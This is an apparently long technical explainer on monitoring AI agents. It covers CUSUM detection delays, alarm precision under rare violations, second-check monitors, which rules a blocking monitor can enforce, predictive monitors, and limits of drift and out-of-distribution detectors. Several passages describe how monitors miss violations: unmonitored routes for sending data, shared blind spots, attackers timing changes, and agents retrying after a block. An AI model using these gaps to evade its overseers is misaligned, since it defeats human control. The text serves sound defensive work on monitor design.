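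The two calculations differ because ln(g)/D assumes a threshold of ln(g), or 13.8. When each run carries so little evidence, the sum needs thousands of runs to climb by chance, so a million runs offer few opportunities for a false alarm and a much lower threshold is enough. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives ln(g) as the best threshold for very large g. An operator using it here would wait about 33,000 runs for an alarm instead of 13,000, and would get a false alarm only once in more than two billion runs, which is far more caution than the operator wanted.

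Even with the shorter delays, if the violations themselves are the monitor's only evidence, several must happen before the best possible procedure can detect that their rate has risen. The exception is a violation that never occurs in normal operation. Then p is zero, D is infinite, and one violation is conclusive, although the monitor can detect it only after it has happened.

The time to a false alarm also varies widely around its average. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that it roughly follows an exponential distribution. A monitor with an average run length of one million runs therefore has about a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 100,000 runs and a 63% chance within the first million.

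### What the bound assumes

The results of Lorden and Moustakides hold for independent observations that follow one known distribution before a sudden, lasting change and another known distribution after it.

Observations from agents are often not independent. If a company adds a badly worded template, all the runs that use it may break the same rule on the same afternoon. CUSUM counts each violation as separate evidence, so a single cause can trigger the alarm. The alarm may be useful if the template is a real problem, but the false alarm rate from the formulas no longer applies. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe later work that extends the lower bound to dependent observations, again for very large g.

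Operators usually have plenty of data on normal behaviour and can estimate p well, but they rarely know q, because they don't know what will go wrong. Wang and Xie warn that CUSUM performs worse when the assumed distributions are wrong, and the loss can be severe. Suppose the operator tunes the monitor for a rise to 10 violations per 1,000 runs, but the true rise is to 2. With this tuning, each violation adds 2.3 to the sum and each clean run subtracts 0.009. At 2 violations per 1,000 runs, the sum falls on average, so it tends to stay near zero even after the change. The alarm comes only when violations happen to cluster, which takes more than three times as long as with the right tuning.

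Tuning for too small a change does less harm than tuning for too large a one. A monitor tuned for a rise to 2 would detect a rise to 10 after about 1,000 runs instead of 610, so it is safer to tune for the smallest change that matters. Other remedies are to run several CUSUMs in parallel, each tuned for a different change, or to estimate the new behaviour while monitoring. Both make the monitor more complicated, and searching for many possible changes makes false alarms more likely.

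The theory fits gradual change badly because there is no single q. If the violation rate rises slowly over months, each early run provides almost no evidence of the change, and the detection delay depends largely on how fast the rate rises.

Statisticians also disagree about whether Lorden's worst case is the right one. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls it overly pessimistic and prefers a criterion by Moshe Pollak, which uses the worst moment for the change but not the worst earlier observations. Moustakides replies that Pollak's criterion assumes the moment of change does not depend on the monitor's earlier observations. That assumption would fail if, for example, an attacker could estimate the sum and waited until it was zero. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that CUSUM's worst case under either criterion is a change that begins when the sum is zero, so the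 dispute makes no difference to the delay for an operator who already uses CUSUM.

The best procedure depends on the criterion. CUSUM in effect picks the single most likely starting point for the change, while the closely related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence over all possible starting points. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* reports that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure has the smallest average delay when the monitor restarts after every false alarm and the real change comes only after many of them. The survey considers this a good description of monitoring for computer attacks. But for large g the procedure's delay also has ln(g)/D as the leading term, so a better procedure can save some observations, but the delay will still be long if each observation gives little evidence of the change.

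### Late and missing answers

The calculations so far assume no wait to find out whether a run broke a rule. Any such wait adds its full length to the delay before the alarm.

Suppose an agent performs 1,000 runs a day, and an audit identifies violations 30 days later. If the violation rate rises from 1 to 2 per 1,000 runs, the wait for the audit increases the total detection delay from 13 days to 43, and the number of violations in that time from 26 to 86. If the rate rises to 10 per 1,000, the delay grows from about 15 hours to almost 31 days, and the number of violations from 6 to about 306. Late audit results therefore do the most harm when the change is large, because the monitor would otherwise have detected it almost immediately.

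Hospital monitoring often includes such a wait by design. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version of CUSUM that records whether each patient had a bad outcome, such as death, within a fixed number of days. If that number is 30, the chart can't count a patient as a success until day 30. The paper therefore suggests that hospitals that know when each outcome occurred may do better with charts that use those times. These charts can respond to an unusual number of early deaths before the 30 days are over.

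Checking only some of the runs also delays detection. If reviewers check a random 1% of runs, and the operator still accepts one false alarm per million checked runs, detecting the small rise takes 13,000 checked runs. That is 1.3 million runs in all, with about 2,600 violations.

A monitor can avoid waiting by using a signal that is available immediately, such as a model's estimate of whether a run looks wrong. But an imperfect signal gives less evidence per run than a more accurate one that arrives later. The operator can choose between them or run a monitor on each.

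### A real detector compared with the bound

Itkin applied the theory to hallucination, in which a language model produces claims that are false or that its source material doesn't support. The monitor reads the model's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is meant to raise an alarm soon after a hallucination begins. Itkin tested detectors on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination.

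Itkin estimated D at 3.5 using 33 measurements per token. For an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the bound is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the hallucinations they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. With the missed hallucinations included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

Most of the improvement over simpler detectors came from judging each token better, and accumulating evidence over time accounted for only about a quarter of the total reduction in delay. A simple linear score had a delay of 31 tokens, while a more flexible score that also looked at each token separately had a delay of 18. Itkin also proved that the delay of a CUSUM-type detector depends on how much of D its score preserves. The best learned score preserved only about a fifth, which makes the delay roughly 4.5 times as long as it could be.

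The 1.3-token figure is uncertain. To estimate D, Itkin assumed that the measurements are normally distributed and independent of each other, which Itkin says in the same paper is wrong for these data. A g of 100 is also small for a formula that is accurate only for large values of g. The finding that better evidence per token matters more than a better method of accumulating it doesn't depend on the exact bound.

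One false alarm per 100 tokens is also far too many for most uses. Itkin's texts averaged about 120 tokens, so about 70% of those without any hallucination would trigger at least one alarm. Limiting this to 1% would require a rate of around one false alarm per 10,000 tokens. A low false alarm rate per tool call or log entry can likewise add up to a very high rate per task.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

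Many monitors judge each case separately instead of looking for a change in the overall rate. Whether their alarms are useful depends on precision (the share that are real), which Bayes' rule gives as

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate of violations, c is the share of them the monitor catches, and f is its false positive rate.

Stefan Axelsson applied this rule to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper begins with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber all the sick people. Psychologists call it the base-rate fallacy when people judge by the test's accuracy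 and forget how rare the disease is.

Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. The share of real alarms depends much more on the false positive rate than on how many intrusions the detector catches. At 100 false alarms a day, no more than about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, are the main limit on how useful such a detector can be.

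The earlier example of Claude Code's checker assumed one violation per 1,000 actions, but violations may be much rarer. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which 10 are violations, and a monitor catches 95% of violations with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises 9.5 true alarms on average and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Reporting only that 99.9% of harmless runs pass without an alarm would be accurate but misleading. In the course slides *Intrusion Detection*, Beznosov (2012) quotes Axelsson's advice to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect. By that standard, the monitor produces about 105 false alarms for each violation it catches.

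The numbers in both examples are assumptions, and the monitor's precision depends heavily on the base rate. If 1% of runs were violations, the same monitor would have a precision of about 91%. An operator who hasn't measured the base rate, for instance by having people check a random sample of runs, can't tell which situation applies. If only 10 runs in a million were violations, even a sample of 100,000 runs would contain only one on average.

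### A second check

The usual response is to send every alarm to a second check before a person sees it. Suppose this check catches 90% of violations and has a false positive rate of 1%. On its own, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, far more than the first monitor. But it has to examine only about 1,010 alarms, so it can be slower and more expensive. For example, it could be a larger model that reads the whole record of the run.

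If the two checks' errors are independent, only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms and about 8.6 of the 9.5 true alarms remain, so precision rises from under 1% to 46%. But the company now misses about 1.4 violations a day instead of 0.5.

However, independence is a strong assumption. Both checks may flag a permitted but unusual job, such as a yearly audit that reads thousands of files, for the same reason. Two language models with similar training may misread the same policy clause in the same way. If neither check has access to the record of a manager's approval, both may flag the approved action. The combined false alarm rate depends on how often the second check wrongly flags cases that the first has already wrongly flagged, which can be far more than 1% of the time. The table shows the effect and the reviewers' time required at 10 minutes per alarm.

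| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second check also flags | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Precision | Review hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 10 | 8.6 | 46% | 3 |
| 10% | 100 | 8.6 | 8% | 18 |
| 50% | 500 | 8.6 | 1.7% | 85 |

In the last row, the second check still has a false positive rate of 1% on all harmless runs, so someone who tested it separately would see nothing wrong with it. To measure the benefit of a second check, the operator has to test it on the first monitor's alarms.

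Shared blind spots matter most when an alarm from either check is enough to flag a violation. If the two checks made independent mistakes, the pair would miss only 0.5% of violations. If the second check misses everything the first one misses, the pair still misses 5%, and the second check only adds false alarms. A second check is therefore most valuable when it uses different evidence, such as the company's approval records, rather than another reading of the same log.

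### From alarms to reviewers' hours

If each alarm takes 10 minutes to review and one person can spend six hours a day reviewing, the monitor without a second check needs 28 full-time reviewers to find fewer than 10 violations a day. With an independent second check, half of one person's time is enough. The 10-minute figure is an assumption, and an alarm about a four-hour session could take much longer to review.

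Most organisations have fewer reviewers than that. Axelsson assumed a single security officer who probably had other duties. Suppose a team of five handles 180 of the roughly 1,010 daily alarms. If the team chooses them at random, it finds on average 1.7 of the day's 10 violations, or 17%, even though the monitor flags 95% of them. If the team works through the alarms in order of arrival, the backlog grows by about 830 a day. After a week, a new alarm would wait about a month for review, far longer than any detection delay calculated above.

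Reviewers may also stop taking alarms seriously. In 2000, Axelsson knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in power stations, factories and ships. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. If that holds for monitors of AI agents, a precision of 46% would still be too low. The calculation of reviewers' hours would also be too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers give the tenth false alarm of the day the same attention as the first.

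*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for waiting before responding to alarms, since acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. A team could, for example, open an investigation only when the same agent has triggered several alarms. This works for an agent that misbehaves repeatedly but doesn't help with a single harmful action, and waiting always adds to the delay.

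### Trading speed for false alarms

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between speed and false alarms with simulated data in which a small change begins at observation 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also given a false alarm at observation 112.

Tolerating more frequent false alarms speeds up detection by an amount that depends on the size of the change. The next table applies Moustakides' formulas to the same two changes in the violation rate.

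| Average run length | Delay for a rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 | Delay for a rise from 1 to 10 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 runs | 7,200 runs (14 violations) | 440 runs (4 violations) |
| 1 million runs | 13,000 runs (26 violations) | 610 runs (6 violations) |
| 10 million runs | 19,000 runs (38 violations) | 770 runs (8 violations) |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 6,000 runs to the delay for the small change but about 160 for the large one, so an operator who worries mainly about large changes can tolerate a high threshold.

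The trade-off is often worse for a monitor that judges runs one at a time. Suppose it gives each run a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless runs and of violations form two bell curves of equal width. If it catches 95% of violations with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the centres of the curves are about 4.7 standard deviations apart. Lowering the threshold to catch 99% raises the false positive rate to about 0.8%. In the company with a million runs a day, this adds about 7,000 false alarms a day to catch 0.4 more violations.

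False alarms can also delay the detection of a change in the rate of violations. Suppose the company's violations double from 10 to 20 a day. Total alarms then rise only from about 1,009 to 1,019 a day, which is hard to distinguish from the random variation in false alarms. A CUSUM that counts raw alarms, set to give one false alarm every 100 days, would need about 26 days to detect the doubling, and more than 500 violations would occur in that time. If reviewers promptly sorted the true alarms from the false ones, a CUSUM that counted only confirmed violations would need little more than a day.

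Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the operator needs evidence that separates violations from harmless runs more clearly. Recording where an agent sends a file, or whether someone approved the transfer, could provide such evidence, as could faster and more complete checks of what happened in each run. In the example with the two bell curves, moving the centres from 4.7 to 6 standard deviations apart would cut false alarms from 1,000 a day to about 7 while still catching 95% of violations. For CUSUM, doubling D roughly halves the delay at a similar rate of false alarms.

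## Theoretical results on which violations can be stopped before they happen

A monitor that detects a rise in violations can't raise an alarm until some have occurred. A blocking monitor can prevent even the first violation, but only for certain kinds of rules, which computer scientists have identified.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that follow a single run step by step and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always happen at a definite step, after which nothing can make the run acceptable again.

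The result follows from the information available to the monitor. The monitor has information about only one run, so the rule must apply to each run separately. It can't determine whether a run that goes wrong will later correct itself, so the rule can't allow for later repair. Basin et al. (2012) summarise this condition as requiring that nothing bad happens at any point in a run that satisfies the rule. Since the monitor must act at some point, every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps.

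The rule "Never send a customer's record outside the company" meets these conditions. The violation happens at the sending step, and no later step can undo it. In a similar example from Schneider, a program may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second state when the program first reads a file, and from then on it blocks every message. *VIGIL* (2026) builds a monitor for AI agents on the same theory.

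Schneider's example is stricter than the rule about customers' records, because it also stops harmless messages. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, so operators can often replace a rule they can't enforce with a stricter one they can. However, the stricter rule blocks some legitimate work, and in the extreme case the monitor forbids everything.

Some safety properties are unenforceable. One example is the requirement that no user wait more than 60 seconds for a service. The violation happens at a definite moment, but stopping the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) makes the general point that an AI system's safeguards can suppress only events that the system controls.

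The proof also assumes that the monitor covers every route to the forbidden result. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden. An agent with a command line could email a record, upload it, or put it into a web address that it then opens. A monitor that checks only the email tool therefore enforces a weaker rule than the company wanted.

### Rules about what must eventually happen

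No finite record of a continuing run can show that the rule "every fault is eventually reported" has been broken, because the next step could still be the report. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes such rules as liveness properties, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation satisfies the rule. Stopping the run after an unreported fault would break the rule, because a stopped agent can't make the report.

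Runtime verification checks a formal rule against a growing record, so it needs three verdicts. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the record could satisfy the rule, and "satisfied" if every continuation would. Otherwise, the verdict is "not yet decidable".

| Rule | When the verdict can be "violated" | When the verdict can be "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Never send a customer's record outside | At the sending step | Only once the run has ended |
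| Eventually report this fault | Only if the run ends without a report | When the agent files the report |
| Eventually report every fault | Only if the run ends with a fault unreported | Only once the run has ended |

If the system never stops, the verdict on the last rule stays undecided forever. One rule in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) requires an agent to eventually file a report on any transaction above $10,000. The paper lists this rule as a safety property, but it is a liveness property by Schneider's definition. The paper's proposed monitor intervenes when the verdict is "violated" and only increases a counter while the verdict is undecided. An agent that kept running and never filed the report would never trigger the intervention, unless the operator set a limit on the counter.

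Such a limit is in effect a deadline. With a deadline of 15 days, the record can show a violation on day 15, but the monitor can't prevent it by stopping the agent, because the deadline passes even if the agent does nothing. A preventive version has to require the agent to file the report before it completes the transaction. The monitor can then block the transaction until the report is filed, though the customer has to wait. Similarly, a rule for faults can forbid the agent from marking a task as finished while a fault is unreported.

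### Rules that compare runs

A single refused loan doesn't show whether a model's decisions differ by race. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "hyperproperty" for a rule about a whole set of runs, such as a ban on decisions that differ by race. The amount of evidence needed to refute a hyperproperty depends on what it requires.

Suppose two applicants who differ only in race must get the same decision. Two runs of the system are enough to show a violation of this rule. Clarkson and Schneider prove that when a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation of such a rule, the rule is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of that many copies of the system running side by side. A lender could therefore run the model twice for each applicant, changing only the recorded race, hold the decision until both results are in, and have a monitor block it if they differ.

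Running the model a second time with the applicant's race changed doubles the computation and tests only the direct use of race. The applicant's postcode, which stays the same in both runs, may carry much of the same information. If the model's answers vary at random, the two results may also differ for reasons unrelated to race.

Now suppose the rule is that approval rates must be equal across groups in the long run. No finite set of decisions can show that this rule has been broken, because later decisions could still even out the rates. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose average response time over all runs must stay below one second. However slow the recorded responses are, enough quick ones could bring the average below the limit.

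Statistical evidence can still be strong. If a lender approves 60% of 1,000 applicants in one group and 50% of 1,000 in another, a gap that large would occur less than once in 100,000 times if the underlying rates were equal. But by then the lender has already decided all 2,000 applications. A monitor could keep the totals within a limit by blocking some decisions near the end of each quarter, but it would then be using race to choose whom to block. This version of the rule is better suited to an after-the-fact monitor, and prevention is better left to the design and testing of the model.

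### Monitors that delay or alter actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold actions back and insert actions of its own. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference with the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds each payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both. If no confirmation comes, the payment never goes out, so the rule holds.

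Ray proves that a monitor which must allow or block each irreversible action immediately can't enforce the rule that every payment must later be confirmed. It may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that would have been confirmed a moment later. Even with perfect information about every proposed action, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which is Schneider's limit.

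A monitor that can hold an action until it is confirmed can prevent more violations, but only if the confirmation can come while the action is on hold. A manager can confirm a held payment, but a supplier who confirms only after receiving the money can't, so the payment would be held forever.

A monitor can also replace an action with a safer one, for example by saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. According to Ray, this doesn't let the monitor enforce more rules, but it can make a mistaken intervention less harmful.

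### Rules that require judgement

These proofs assume that the monitor recognises a forbidden step when the agent proposes it. A model that judges whether an email contains personal information, for example, will sometimes be wrong.

For any given information about an action, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. Ray derives this trade-off from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. No combination of models using the same information can do better.

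A developer can still choose a threshold that limits the share of missed violations. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from recorded violations and requires future violations to resemble them. If there are n recorded violations, a new one has about a 1 in n + 1 chance of looking less suspicious than all of them. Guaranteeing an average miss rate of at most 5% therefore takes at least 19 recorded violations. With fewer, the method can guarantee that limit only by blocking everything. Ray's test of 23 model judges used about half of its 35 violations for calibration, which was too few for a 5% limit, so the calibrated threshold blocked every action for all 23 judges.

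Long runs need more data. To keep the chance of any missed violation in a 20-step run below 5%, the simplest version of the method divides the 5% equally among the steps. This allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 recorded violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but future runs must then resemble the recorded ones as a whole.

### Acting on a predicted violation

Blocking the forbidden step is sometimes too late. A car can't stop instantly, and an agent may cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. *SafetyDrift* (2026) points out that a monitor checking each of these steps separately would probably approve them all. A predictive monitor instead estimates the probability that the run will break a rule later, and intervenes when the estimate is too high.

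*SafetyDrift* and *ProbGuard* (Wang, 2025) both model a run as a Markov chain, in which the run moves between a limited number of states and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. Wang estimates these probabilities from past runs. In *SafetyDrift*, the state records which data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible.

Suppose past runs of an agent give the following probabilities for each step.

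| Current state | No change | Reads customer records | Finishes safely | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records read | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Records read | 75% | – | 20% | 5% |

Once the agent has read the records, the risk that it breaks the rule at the next step is only 5%. But the run continues until the agent either finishes safely or breaks the rule, and it is four times as likely to finish safely, so the probability of an eventual violation is 20%. At the start of the run, that probability is about 13%, because two-thirds of runs reach the records.

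If the monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of a violation exceeds 15%, it stops every run as soon as the agent reads the records. This prevents all the violations, but four out of five stopped runs would have finished safely. A monitor that could recognise and block the forbidden step would stop only the remaining one in five. The predictive monitor intervenes earlier, by about four steps on average in this example, but without certainty about which runs need stopping. A milder response, such as withdrawing the agent's access to email, can reduce the disruption to safe runs.

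The estimate is also uncertain. If it comes from 20 past runs that reached the records, of which four broke the rule, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Like other baselines, the estimate can become useless when the underlying model is updated. The states must include whatever separates safe from unsafe runs. If they don't record who asked for the data, a permitted audit and a leak get the same estimate.

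### Why no detector catches every unknown problem

Operators have no rule to enforce against problems that nobody has foreseen, but they can use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognise inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector judging one input at a time works against every possible departure from the normal distribution, even if it has an exact description of that distribution.

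The proof uses the fact that a detector gives many different inputs the same score. A new distribution can therefore have different inputs but exactly the same mix of scores. The detector flags these inputs as often as normal ones, which is no better than chance. In one example, normal points scatter around a centre in a bell curve, and the score depends only on a point's distance from the centre. Moving every point onto one diagonal line, at the same distance as before, leaves all the scores unchanged. The payroll leak described earlier similarly went unnoticed because the score used only the order of the agent's calls.

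A monitor that compared a hundred points at once could detect the line, but only after many of them had arrived, and only if it measured direction as well as distance.

Zhang and colleagues also show that if the same input can occur both in normal use and as part of a problem, every detector makes some errors. Without such overlap, perfect knowledge of normal inputs would be enough, but nobody can test whether an overlap exists. Small errors in the model of normal inputs can also make detection fail. Suppose a million normal inputs are equally likely and 10,000 strange ones never occur. A model that wrongly gives the strange inputs 1% of the total probability assigns each of them a higher probability than any normal input.

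In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn from normal data alone. They proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method approaches the best available detector for every kind of departure as the data grow.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of an agent's normal file transfers are between 5 and 10 megabytes, and none are larger. If all future violations are also between 5 and 10 megabytes, a good detector may have to flag that range. If they are all larger than 10 megabytes, it should not. The normal data are identical in both cases, so no method can learn from them which detector to use. Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even when normal data and violations don't overlap, if the possible inputs are unlimited and the detectors are limited in complexity.

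They also found conditions under which learning works, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the normal ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) considers a weaker goal that lets the amount of data needed depend on the problem. This goal is often achievable, which may help explain why detectors are useful in practice despite the impossibility results.

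But a method's success at detecting one kind of departure from familiar data is weak evidence that it will detect another. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared several well-known methods on 16 pairs of normal and unfamiliar datasets and found that none was inherently better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common detectors measure how far an input is from familiar data or how uncertain the model is, and that neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution.

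An operator can respond by listing the departures that matter, such as changed units of measurement or unusually large transfers, and testing a detector on each. The theorems don't rule out good results on such a list, but those results can't reliably predict how the detector will perform on departures that nobody thought to include.

### When blocking is worth the cost

Even when a monitor can block an action, it may be better to let the action through and check it later. Let p be the probability that the action breaks a rule, H the harm if a violation goes ahead, and C the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

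p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C / (H + C). H should include only the harm that remains after later detection and repair, which makes it much smaller for reversible actions.

Suppose an agent edits internal records in a database that keeps all earlier versions. An after-the-fact monitor finds 90% of wrong edits. Each one it finds costs $20 to reverse, and each one it misses costs $200, so the average harm per wrong edit is $38. The same agent also emails customer files to outside addresses, where a wrong email causes $50,000 of irreversible harm. In both cases, the probability of a violation is 2%.

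| | Edit with version history | Email to an outside address |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a violation (H) | $38 | $50,000 |
| Cost of stopping a legitimate action (C) | $2 | $10 |
| Expected harm if allowed | $0.76 | $1,000 |
| Expected cost if blocked | $1.96 | $9.80 |
| Probability above which blocking is better | 5% | 0.02% |

The monitor should allow the edit and block the email. The acceptable rate of false alarms also differs between the two. In the earlier example of a company with a million runs a day, fewer than 1% of alarms were real. If every alarm concerned an email like this one, blocking would still be worthwhile, because it would avoid about $470 of expected harm per alarm and cost about $10. Blocking would not be worthwhile if the alarms concerned edits like this one.

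The simple rule leaves out what the agent does after a block, when it may give up, ask the user, or try another route. Ray therefore compares p × H − (1 − p) × C with the difference in expected later costs between blocking and allowing. If half of the blocked violations reached the outside address by an unmonitored route, blocking the email would avoid $500 of expected harm instead of $1,000.

Ray describes two systems that behave identically until a monitor blocks something. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Operators can't tell which kind they have from records of runs without blocking, so they have to run the system with the blocking monitor switched on.

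The rule also needs an estimate of p, which is hard to get when violations are rare. The threshold for the email is one violation in 5,000 actions, so an operator without a very large sample can reasonably require approval for every such email instead of relying on an estimate. For the edit, the main uncertainty is how long it stays reversible, because restoring the old record costs $20 only until a colleague or another agent acts on the wrong one.

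## Experiments with drift detectors on changing data

A monitor that blocks individual predictions can't catch a slow decline in their quality, because no single prediction breaks a rule. The operator has to notice the decline across many cases. To compare drift detectors, researchers change a stream of data at a known point, or choose data in which a known change occurred, and count the cases that pass before each detector raises an alarm.

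### Detecting any change in the inputs

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting input drift in images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles. They altered the new data by adding noise, removing images from one category, or making tiny changes that fool an image classifier. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. Each detector compared between 10 and 10,000 new images with unaltered ones, with a false alarm limit of 5%. Because the images came in fixed batches, the experiment measured how many images a detector needs to detect drift, not how long it takes in a continuous stream.

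A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 numbers, too many to compare reliably one by one, so most of the detectors summarised each image first. The summary that worked best across the alterations was the set of probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to the ten categories. The detector then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each probability. This test finds the value where the share of old images falling below it differs most from the share of new images. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the detector limited each of the ten tests to 0.5%.

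Such a test needs many new images to detect a small change. With 10,000 reference images and 100 new ones, the two shares must differ by about 17 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 new images, a difference of about 2.4 points is enough. An alteration that affects 10% of the images can change the true share by at most 10 points, so 100 new images are usually too few to reveal it, however severe it is.

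Rabanser and colleagues trained a second kind of classifier to tell old images from new ones. It helped show what had changed, because a person could look at the images it most confidently identified as new. They suggested labelling those images and checking whether the deployed model gets them right, since many changes in the inputs do no harm.

Repeated testing also makes a false alarm more likely. If an operator runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%, even if nothing changes.

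### Detecting an unacceptable loss of performance

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, addressed both problems with a test for whether the model's error rate (or another measure of loss) has risen by more than the operator will tolerate. The operator can check the result after every case.

In one example of harmless drift, the share of cases in one category falls from 70% to 30%. Any detector of input drift should flag this change, but the two categories are so easy to separate that the model still works well. A model with the best dividing line for the old mix would misclassify about 3% of the new cases, compared with 2% of the old ones.

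The test has three steps:

1. Before launch, the operator calculates a cautious upper estimate of the model's normal error rate from cases with known answers.
2. During use, the monitor calculates a cautious lower estimate of the current error rate and updates it as correct answers arrive.
3. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance.

Uncertainty about the model's normal error rate adds to the tolerance. Suppose a model makes errors in 8% of 1,000 test cases. A simple bound at 97.5% confidence puts its normal error rate at no more than 12.3%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower confidence bound on the error rate in use exceeds 17.3%. If the model makes errors in 8% of 10,000 test cases instead, this threshold falls to 14.4%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds, which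 allow earlier alarms when the losses vary little.

The test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it doesn't require drift to be sudden. But if performance may keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since launch, which responds slowly after a long good period. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 500 cases to reach 10%, or another 5,000 if the jump comes after 10,000 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also describe a version that starts a new test at every case, so that some tests use only recent data.

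*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) offers another way to detect only harmful changes. The method's expected delay is shorter for changes that increase the model's average loss more.

An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If errors rise from 10% to 30% among a tenth of patients, the overall rate rises by only 2 points, so a monitor with a 5-point tolerance should not raise an alarm. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore propose looking for the affected groups as well. Under their plan, a hospital first tests for a change in the data, and tests performance only if it finds one. This saves effort, but if the first test misses a change, the hospital won't go on to test performance. Their test for concept drift also needs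 correct answers, and a hospital that has those could test performance directly.

### How a test by betting works

Many newer detectors measure evidence as winnings in an imaginary betting game. The game must be fair or unfavourable to the gambler while nothing is wrong, so large winnings are evidence of a problem.

Suppose an operator accepts an error rate of up to 10%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets all the money on each prediction. A wrong prediction multiplies the money by 2.8, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the first five predictions are correct, wrong, wrong, correct and wrong, the $1 becomes $0.80, $2.24, $6.27, $5.02 and then $14.05.

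The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $100. If the error rate stays at or below 10%, Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that this happens in at most 1% of games, however long they last, because no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching $100. If 2% of games reached that amount, the gambler would end with at least $2 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The operator can therefore check the total after every case and still keep the risk of a false alarm at or below 1%.

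If the error rate rises to 30%, the gambler typically reaches $100 after about 30 cases. If it rises only to 15%, the gambler would usually lose money with the same multipliers, and would need about 380 cases to reach $100 even with the best multipliers for this change (1.5 and 0.94). The logarithm of the winnings is a running total of evidence like the one in CUSUM, so betting doesn't avoid the lower bound on delay.

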